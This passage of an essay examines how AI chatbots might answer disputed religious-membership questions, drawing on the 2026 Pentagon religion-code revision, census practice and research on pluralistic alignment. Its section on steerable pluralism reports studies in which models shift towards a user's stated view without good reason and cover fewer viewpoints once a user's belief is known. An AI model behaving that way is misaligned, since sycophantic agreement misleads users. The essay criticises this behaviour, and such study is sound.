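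One objection is that *p* may not mean much. If the parties disagree mainly about the standard for applying a word, there may be no fact for the group to be right about, and *p* becomes something like confidence that the group's standard is the better one. Another objection is about how to add up harms. If a million members of a minority would each suffer 100 units of harm from exclusion, and a billion members of the majority would each suffer a tenth of a unit from inclusion, the total harms are equal. The argument works only if a severe harm to one person counts for more than the same amount spread thinly over many people. That assumption is plausible but should be stated.

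The Messianic case is the hardest for this argument because the excluding side is also small. The world has roughly 16 million Jews, fewer than the 17 million or so members the Latter-day Saint church reports. For Jews, the harm from inclusion is the disguised missionary work that Jews for Judaism complains of. After centuries in which Christian rulers pressed Jews to convert, many Jews take the name "Messianic Judaism" as a claim that Jews can become Christians without giving anything up. Exclusion also harms Messianic believers, in some cases through hostility and the loss of immigration rights. If the two harms are about equal, the threshold is 0.5 and the argument gives the group's claim no advantage.

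The argument supports following the claims of vulnerable groups when the other side has little to lose. The case for accepting the group's claim is therefore strong for Ahmadis, moderate for Latter-day Saints in the United States, and weak or absent for Messianic Jews. A developer who relies on this argument is applying a rule about harm, which often gives the same result as self-identification, and would have to drop self-identification where the results differ.

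### What censuses and surveys do

Census offices and pollsters also serve people of all faiths, and most of them record whatever religion people say they belong to. The defender argues that a chatbot should do the same, for the same reasons. An interviewer can't test anyone's theology, different interviewers would apply different tests, and people who expected a test might refuse to answer.

Those are good reasons to record an answer, but recording an answer doesn't mean endorsing it. When a pollster publishes a figure for Muslims, it counts the people who said they were Muslims, and the report normally explains this. A chatbot that writes "Ahmadis are Muslims" without such an explanation goes beyond what the survey found.

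Researchers also do more sorting than the argument suggests. The Christian Church (Disciples of Christ) and the Churches of Christ both grew out of the same nineteenth-century American movement. The Pew Research Center puts the Disciples in a mainline Protestant family and the Churches of Christ in an evangelical one, according to *Latest Pentagon Revision of Religion Affiliation Codes Creates Fresh Problems*, an article in a Christian newsletter from Word&Way. Respondents name their church, and the researchers decide which family it belongs to. Disputes about Latter-day Saints are usually about how to classify their church. Everyone accepts that a person who says "I'm a Latter-day Saint" is one, but accepting that answer doesn't help researchers decide whether to file it under "Christian".

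### The Pentagon's list

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to make this kind of decision in public. It keeps a code for each service member's religion so that chaplains can plan their work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the old list of 211 codes was unmanageable, and on 20 May his under secretary for personnel, Anthony Tata, signed a memo that replaced it with a list of 31. Military.com was the first to report the change, and the department released the full text on 5 June, according to *Defense Department's Streamlining of Religious Affiliation Codes Got It into Theological Debate* (2026), a post on the law blog Religion Clause.

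On the new list, 21 entries began with the word "Christian", as in "Christian - Baptist", but the entry for The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints did not. Word&Way, which is very critical of Hegseth, doubts that he imposed the view of his own evangelical churches, as many people assumed. Those churches reject Jehovah's Witnesses and Christian Scientists as firmly as they reject Latter-day Saints, yet both groups received the label. Anyone applying the Nicene Creed would have left the Witnesses out first. Carelessness seems at least as likely as theology, though the department would not say whom it had consulted.

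Utah's two senators, Mike Lee and John Curtis, both Republicans and Latter-day Saints, objected within days. Some Democrats did too, including Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, according to NOTUS's *The Pentagon Changed Its Religious Classifications After Outrage From LDS Lawmakers*. Curtis said that a government body should not describe a faith in a way that "contradicts the religion's own foundational tenets", and that Latter-day Saints are "unequivocally Christian". Lee complained mainly of unequal treatment. He said the government had no business recognising the Christianity of "literally every other religious sect that worships Jesus Christ — with one exception", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After Mormon lawmakers object, Pentagon revises Christian religious categories* (2026). He added that he was not talking about what individual Christians might think.

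The department could have answered Lee's complaint by giving Latter-day Saints the label or by removing it from everyone. On 8 June, after Lee had spoken to President Trump, it removed the label. CBS News' *Pentagon updates religious codes after criticism from Mormons* reports that the department called the earlier labels a mistake and said, "The Pentagon's job is not to adjudicate theological debates". The department declined to say whether Lee's campaign was the reason.

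The Pentagon's final list does not classify Latter-day Saints as Christians. AP's *Pentagon updates list of faith traditions after LDS senators complain* (2026) reports that the list removes the label from 20 other traditions, including Catholics, Lutherans and Pentecostals. The removal was incomplete, since "Christian (Non-Denominational)" and "Orthodox Christian" are still entry names. Both senators praised the change. Two politicians don't speak for a church, but their reaction suggests that some people who object to exclusion will be content if nobody gets a label.

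That solution is open to anyone writing a list who can leave out the disputed heading, but it doesn't help when a user asks directly. Mark Movsesian, a law professor whose comments TaxProf Blog also reproduces, calls the Pentagon's response clever but says it manages the problem without eliminating it, because governments have to classify religions for taxes, prisons, hospitals and much else. Daniel Darling, an evangelical who believes the Latter-day Saint church is outside historic Christianity, says whether the first list was right depends on what the classification is for.

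If the purpose was to plan chaplains' work, both versions had worse faults than the missing label. The revision also dropped "Christian - Other", which left the Disciples of Christ and the United Church of Christ without an accurate entry. Most news reports still gave the total as 31, but the U.S. Marine Corps' *IMPLEMENTATION OF REVISED DEPARTMENT OF WAR RELIGIOUS AFFILIATION CODES* (2026), an order to Marines to update their records, gives it as 30. The first version removed the entries for atheists, Wiccans, pagans and Unitarian Universalists, according to AP's *Defense Department slashes its religious designations list from more than 200 choices* (2026), but kept "agnostic" and "no religion". Word&Way could not find a suitable place for Messianic Jews. A Messianic Jew who went by his own self-identification would choose "Judaism", and planners would then count him towards the demand for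 rabbis, although he probably wants a different chaplain.

The department kept a second system that puts no such limits on self-identification. Service members can put any religion on their identification tags, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From 200-Plus to 31*, and chaplains may rely on those tags when someone is wounded. Free text serves the person it describes, even though planners need a fixed list to produce totals. The same division would suit a chatbot fairly well, since it can use a user's own words when helping her write about her life, whatever categories it needs for a table.

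The Marine Corps issued its order on the codes on 11 August and withdrew it ten days later without giving a reason (U.S. Marine Corps, *CANCELLATION OF MARADMIN 361/26*, 2026). The Air Force adopted the codes in September and set deadlines for its members to choose one. It will change the records of anyone who doesn't (Military Times, *Airmen, guardians to update religious affiliation to align with Pentagon policy*, 2026), so some people will receive a religious code they never picked. On 30 October, American Atheists, a civil rights organisation, sued the department in federal court (American Atheists, 2026). It argues that the department owes service members an explanation for dropping 180 religions (Terrill, *Atheists sue Pentagon over religious affiliation changes*, December 2026).

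### Where self-identification stops

Any sensible version of this default would reject some claims. An exception should follow from the reasons for trusting people's claims in the first place, not just spare the default's defenders an awkward result.

Insincere claims are the easiest exception to justify. Believers know their own commitments, but that is no reason to trust someone who is joking. In the 2001 census of England and Wales, about 390,000 people gave their religion as Jedi, after the knights in *Star Wars*, and the statisticians counted them under "no religion". Courts make similar exceptions. The US Supreme Court said in *Thomas* that a claim might be "so bizarre, so clearly nonreligious in motivation" that it deserved no protection, and the European Court of Human Rights protects only views with enough "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance".

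Testing for sincerity is risky because excluding bodies often allege insincerity. Pakistani law treats Ahmadis as people who pose as Muslims, and critics of Messianic Judaism call it a disguise. A principled test would therefore presume that people are sincere and require doubters to give evidence other than the disputed doctrine. Praying, marrying and burying the dead under a name for generations shows sincerity in a way that writing "Jedi" once on a form does not. The test also shouldn't treat a belief as insincere because it is strange. Some people who began as *Star Wars* fans may now practise Jediism in earnest, and a chatbot cannot tell that they don't.

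**Claims about ancestry** need a different exception. Black Hebrew Israelite movements vary, but they teach that Black Americans, and in some versions other peoples, descend from the ancient Israelites. Most were founded in the United States since the late nineteenth century. (Their members are distinct from the many Black Jews who belong to ordinary Jewish congregations.) A member knows better than anyone whether he keeps the Sabbath and regards himself as an Israelite, but he has no special knowledge of who his ancestors were three thousand years ago. Historians have found no good evidence for the general claim of descent. A model can describe his religion as he does and still state the evidence plainly.

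Some of these groups also teach that other Jews are impostors. The principle of self-identification can't support that part of the claim, because those Jews also identify themselves as Jews, and their word counts for as much. The principle gives people authority only over what they call themselves. This makes it harder to apply to Messianic Judaism, because the claimed name describes a religion that other people share. A Messianic believer can say with authority that he keeps the Sabbath as an act of Jewish faith, but it is less clear that he can say on his own authority what Judaism includes.

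**Divided groups** are a problem for this approach because someone has to speak for them. Turkey held seven workshops on the Alevi question in 2009 and 2010, and the final report noted that some researchers regard Alevism as a Sufi order, others as a branch of Islam, and a minority as a religion in its own right. It recommended that the definition be left entirely to Alevis, which is admirable but doesn't settle which Alevis to ask. The two court cases also differ on whose view counts. The European court refers to a community's highest spiritual authorities, although it also says that the state must not favour one leader of a divided community. The American court protected one Witness whose reading of his faith differed from his friend's.

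The argument that people know their own commitments best supports the individual's claim over the group's, since only individuals have commitments. A principled version of self-identification would accept each person's description of themselves and speak for the whole group only when its members largely agree. For Alevis or Lingayats, the model would have to report that members disagree. It could not give a simple answer about the group, but the case for self-identification does not depend on having one.

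The same respect should extend to people who refuse a name, such as the Lingayats who say they are not Hindus. But some names describe history rather than allegiance. Certain Baptists deny that they are Protestants because they believe their churches existed before the Reformation. A historian who calls them Protestants is making a claim about where their churches came from, and the Baptists can be wrong about that like anyone else.

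A defender of the default could not accept an exception for every claim that offends a large religious body. Sunni authorities object to the Ahmadi claim at least as strongly as Jewish authorities object to the Messianic one, so this exception would remove the default in exactly the disputed cases. Disguised missionary work is a better basis for an exception because its harm depends on someone being misled, but a note about what the congregation believes is enough to prevent that harm.

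## Reporting both claims or adopting the asker's standpoint

A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to side with either the majority or the minority by default can have it report the competing claims or answer from the user's own standpoint. Computer scientists study such designs as *pluralistic alignment*, which means building a model to serve people whose values and beliefs conflict. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds.

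An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from a standpoint that someone specifies, such as a culture or a school of thought. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

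The table shows a constructed answer of each kind to "Are Ahmadis Muslim?" The distributional one uses the 2011 poll of Pakistani Muslims.

| Kind | Constructed answer | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims and recite the same declaration of faith as other Muslims. Most Sunni and Shia scholars say they are not Muslims, because the larger Ahmadi branch accepts a prophet after Muhammad. Historians of religion usually treat the movement as part of Islam." | Which views are reasonable |
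| Steerable, for a user who wants the Sunni position | "No. In Sunni teaching, prophethood ended with Muhammad, and anyone who follows a later prophet has left Islam." | Whose standpoint the user means |
| Distributional, matched to Pakistani Muslims | "No" in 67 runs out of 100, "Yes" in 7 and "I don't know" in 26 | Which population to match |

All three decisions turn out to involve the membership dispute that the developer was trying to stay out of.

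### Which views are reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". They call an answer *correct* if people can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds accept it. A Sunni scholar might consider "no" correct on the grounds that the Quran settles the matter, while a sociologist might consider "yes" correct on the grounds that Ahmadis plainly practise a form of Islam. Neither would see any need for the model to report several views.

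The words "various backgrounds" probably rule out both of them, so the model should report more than one view. But it is still unclear whose agreement makes a view reasonable. If a developer required 10% support, "yes" would be unreasonable in Pakistan, where 7% of Muslims gave that answer in the Pew Research Center poll, and reasonable in Bangladesh, where 40% did.

The most developed attempt to measure a window of reasonable views has a similar problem. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,209 Americans and gave each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well the answers of eight models represented them. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike, and treated a group's viewpoint as covered if its average rating for an answer was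 at least 4 out of 5. On average, models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints. (The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.)

About 60 people answered each question. Roughly 1% of American adults are Muslims, so a question about Ahmadis would on average have had less than one Muslim respondent. The resulting window would reflect what American non-Muslims think about who is a Muslim.

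Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer a weighted score, in which more widely held viewpoints count for more. Weighting is sensible when there are many rare viewpoints, but it works badly here. Suppose 99% of the people surveyed say Ahmadis are not Muslims and 1% say they are. An answer that gives only the majority view covers one of two viewpoints, so it scores 0.5 unweighted. With weighting it scores 0.99, although it omits Ahmadis' own view.

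Equal weighting has its own flaw. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. If a developer treats the two Ahmadi branches as separate views and combines the Sunni and Shia objections, the count is two to one for "yes". Combining the branches and separating Sunnis from Shias reverses the result.

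Wu and Bodhwani suggest asking several well-sampled groups which views each finds defensible. They found no study that had evaluated Overton pluralism by country or subgroup this way. On whether Ahmadis are Muslims, a developer would still have to decide whether a view needs support from every group or just one. If every group had to agree, both "yes" and "no" would probably fail, since each side thinks the other is wrong about Islam. If one group were enough, both would pass, but so would the accusation, common among the Ahmadi movement's Pakistani opponents, that the British created it to weaken Islam.

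A model can leave out that accusation or report it as unsupported, because it is a historical claim that historians can check. No comparable evidence decides whether belief in a later prophet is compatible with Islam. A workable rule would therefore be to attribute each verdict to the people who hold it and to check factual claims as usual. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that a pluralistic system should not present every preference people express.

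Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window can create false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. The Overton answer in the table does this by mentioning "most Sunni and Shia scholars". But a scholar who considers the matter settled may object to seeing his ruling listed beside other opinions. Kadous and colleagues noticed a similar problem in the religious advice that scored badly in their test, where models often restated a binding rule as an option that some people find helpful. They argue that this reticence belongs to a secular therapeutic outlook, which is a moral tradition of its own despite being presented as neutral. A model can partly answer the objection by adding that Sunni scholars regard the question as closed, since that is part of their view.

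### Whose standpoint the user means

Adopting a standpoint is easiest to defend when the user names it. A teacher who asks for the Sunni position on Ahmadis should get it. But if a user writes only "I'm a Muslim. Are Ahmadis Muslims?", a reply from "the Muslim standpoint" depends on whether the user could be an Ahmadi. A model that rules this out because she calls herself a Muslim has excluded Ahmadis from Islam before answering her question.

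The test by Kadous and colleagues makes this assumption in a mostly harmless way. In its Islamic scenarios, the added line describes the user as "a practising Muslim", and the judges score the advice against a thirteenth-century collection of Muhammad's sayings that Sunnis revere. An Ahmadi would probably accept most of the advice about honesty or duty to parents. But if she asked who is a Muslim, the same assumption would be wrong about her standpoint.

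Broad labels also hide disagreement within a group. When Kadous and colleagues first wrote scenarios for Protestants, they used one guide for six denominational families. On a scale from −1 to 1, models that received the guide averaged 0.79 on the Lutheran scenarios but 0.32 on the Methodist ones. The researchers concluded that they were measuring which denomination the guide resembled. They then answered 50 pastoral questions using the texts of seven Protestant traditions, one tradition at a time, and the concrete advice was the same on 78% of the questions. The final test uses only questions on which the traditions agree, and the researchers say they don't yet have a method for the others.

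On membership questions, a group's members may also disagree with its official teaching. About 40% of white evangelicals in the 2007 American poll said that Mormonism is a Christian religion. If a model always says "no" when it learns that the user is an evangelical, it agrees with most pastors but misrepresents a large minority of evangelicals. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that a change in a model's answers does not show that it represents the group faithfully. Researchers have to compare the answers with what the group's members think.

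Researchers disagree over whether tailoring answers to each user counts as pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes it under steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate matter, because a system can predict what one user prefers without representing any disagreement. Their distinction seems right for questions about religious membership. If a chatbot tells a Latter-day Saint that Latter-day Saints are Christians and tells an evangelical that they are not, it confirms each user's view without explaining why the other disagrees.

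*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) extends this criticism to all three kinds of pluralism. A model's answers can look varied across all its users while each user hears only their own view. Some evidence supports this. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user's belief was revealed. In what they describe as a small experiment, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's view on contested questions, often without a good reason. Neither result is specifically about religious membership.

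Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to change its position only for a reason. Suppose a chatbot says that Ahmadis accept a prophet after Muhammad. It should correct itself if the user points out that the Lahore branch does not, but not if the user merely repeats that Ahmadis are heretics. The right response is less clear if the user quotes the verse that calls Muhammad the "Seal of the Prophets". A Sunni would consider this the best possible reason, while an Ahmadi reads the verse differently. The researchers acknowledge the problem of who decides what counts as a principled reason.

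As an easy precaution, a chatbot can name the standpoint in its answer. "In Sunni teaching, no" gives the teacher what she asked for and shows other readers whose view it is.

### Which population to match

Sorensen and colleagues themselves ask who the target population should be for a general model such as ChatGPT. Based on Pew Research Center figures, a model matched to Pakistani Muslims would usually say "no", while one matched to Malaysian or Thai Muslims would usually have to claim not to know about a subject it could easily explain.

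The developer can't avoid the dispute by choosing "the world's Muslims" as the population to poll, because a pollster would first have to decide whether to interview Ahmadis. Social pressure can also distort the poll's results. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* argues that the distribution of opinion in a society reflects power and institutions. In Pakistan, anyone who accepts Ahmadis as Muslims has an obvious reason not to tell an interviewer.

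Matching the overall figures also shows very little about how a model treats each group. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example of two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swapped the two groups' answers would still match the overall 50%, as would a model that agreed with every user.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys, which is one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. It seems a poor default for conversation, because the user gets one verdict and cannot tell that it was chosen more or less at random. A chatbot can give her the same information by reporting the poll.

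### A two-part answer

A simpler default has two parts. The model describes the group by its own name and its place in religious history, and then says who rejects its claim and why. For Latter-day Saints, a constructed answer might read:

"Joseph Smith founded The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in New York State in 1830, in a largely Protestant society. Its members call themselves Christians because they profess faith in Jesus Christ as the Son of God and saviour. Many other churches disagree, because Latter-day Saints reject the Trinity and accept scriptures besides the Bible."

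This works fairly well. Latter-day Saints would add that God was restoring the original church, but they accept the date and the founder. Most critics could accept the second sentence, though some would object if it said "worship Jesus Christ", because they think Latter-day Saints worship a different Jesus. The words "for that reason" also matter, because without them only the critics' view would be given with a reason, which is the same imbalance as in Grok's reply about Marjorie Taylor Greene.

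Some users will find the answer evasive because it contains no plain "yes" or "no". But it needn't be long. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to cover more perspectives gave shorter answers than untrained models with no length limit.

With Messianic Jews, the difficulty begins in the descriptive part. Messianic believers say that they are returning to the faith of Jesus's first followers, who were Jews. Their critics say that the movement is an outgrowth of Protestant missions to Jews. Both can cite real history. The first followers of Jesus were indeed Jews, and the Messianic Jewish Alliance of America was called the Hebrew Christian Alliance of America until 1975. A description that begins in the first century favours the believers, and one that begins with the missions favours their critics. Even the group's own name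 contains the disputed word. One possible answer is:

"The modern Messianic movement took shape in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s, partly out of Protestant missions to Jews. Its members see it as a return to the faith of Jesus's first Jewish followers and call it a form of Judaism. Orthodox, Conservative and Reform Jewish authorities regard it as Christianity, because it teaches that Jesus is the messiah and usually that he is divine. Members with a Jewish mother are still Jews under traditional Jewish law."

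A Messianic believer could complain that the first sentence makes his faith sound like a missionary strategy, and a rabbi could complain that the second repeats what the missionaries say. Neither could easily point to a false statement, so the answer is still useful, but it doesn't begin from a description that both sides would choose. The two-part default works best when the parties agree about which facts matter, as they mostly do in the case of Latter-day Saints.

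### When to mention the dispute

The two-part answer suits a direct question about whether a group belongs to a religion. If a model also raised the dispute every time it mentioned a group, only minorities would have their status questioned. Someone who asks for a recipe for funeral potatoes, a casserole popular among Latter-day Saints in Utah, doesn't need to hear that many churches deny that Latter-day Saints are Christians. A model would never add a comparable note to a recipe for Irish soda bread, saying that Latter-day Saints believe the Catholic Church has lost its priestly authority.

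That comparison suggests that the model should mention the dispute only where it would mention a similar dispute about a larger group, or where omitting it would mislead the user about something that affects the task. For example, a newcomer looking for a synagogue needs to know what a Messianic congregation believes about Jesus, but someone asking about the congregation's parking does not.

When the model writes a list, it can give one criterion that applies to everyone on it. If a list of Muslim Nobel laureates is headed "people who described themselves as Muslims", Abdus Salam can appear on it without a qualifying note, and a reader who uses a stricter criterion can see why he is included.

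*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that a model that withholds its stance is unlikely to be neutral in effect, because users can read silence as approval. The paper is about users who describe their own conduct, so its results may not carry over to religious labels, but its reasoning seems to apply when a request depends on the disputed claim. For example, a parent might write, "Ahmadis aren't Muslims, so help me ask the school to keep Ahmadi children out of the Muslim prayer room." A model that drafted the letter without comment would appear to accept the premise. The model should at least say that Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims and that the letter asks the school to exclude children from worship.

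### Tasks that need a single answer

Some tasks require the model to choose one view. Filling in a form is usually the easiest of these, because the form is about the user. If a Latter-day Saint asks for help with a hospital form that offers "Christian", "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Other", the model should suggest "Christian" if that is what he calls himself. It can add that he may want to write in the name of his church, so that the hospital calls the right clergy.

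Pakistan's identity-card and passport forms are a much harder case. An Ahmadi can register as a Muslim only by signing a declaration that Ahmadis are not Muslims, and registering as a non-Muslim also denies his faith. A model should explain what each option commits him to and its legal risks, suggest that he consult a lawyer who knows such cases, and leave the choice to him.

The definition of "Christian" affects a count of Christians more in some countries than in others. In the United States, leaving out Latter-day Saints lowers the Christian share of adults by about two percentage points. In Tonga, where roughly a fifth of the people are Latter-day Saints, it lowers the Christian share from nearly everyone to about three-quarters of the population. A model can give the figure based on self-identification and add the figure that excludes Latter-day Saints where the difference is large.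 If there is room for only one number, the model should at least use the same rule for every group and country. Otherwise it could repeat the Pentagon's mistake of labelling Jehovah's Witnesses Christian but not Latter-day Saints.

Translation is easier in principle because the translator is reporting someone else's words. If an Urdu newspaper calls Ahmadis "Qadianis", translating this as "Ahmadi Muslims" would hide the writer's hostility. The model should keep "Qadianis" and explain in a note that Ahmadis consider the word an insult. Similarly, shortening "Ahmadi Muslims" to "Ahmadis" removes the author's claim that Ahmadis are Muslims. If the author is an Ahmadi in Pakistan, the model should translate the phrase faithfully and warn her that she could be prosecuted for publishing it.

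A model can also **ask which sense the user means**. This is useful when the possible answers differ and a wrong guess would force the user to redo work. Before building a table of Christian populations for 50 countries, a model could ask, "Should I include everyone who identifies as Christian, or only members of churches that accept the Nicene Creed?" For a quick question, it is usually better to answer in the most likely sense, name that sense and offer the other. The model should word the options neutrally, because asking "all Christians or only true Christians?" takes a side.

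The model should ask about the purpose of the task rather than the user's faith. The purpose usually determines the right category, and an Ahmadi in Lahore may have good reason not to tell a chatbot what she believes.

When software has a model label thousands of biographies by religion, the model has nobody to ask which definition to use. The developer has to choose the criterion, and should preferably add a second column that records the basis for each label. Abdus Salam's row would contain "Muslim" in the first column and "self-identification" in the second. Someone who needs a different definition could then find the disputed entries and reclassify them.
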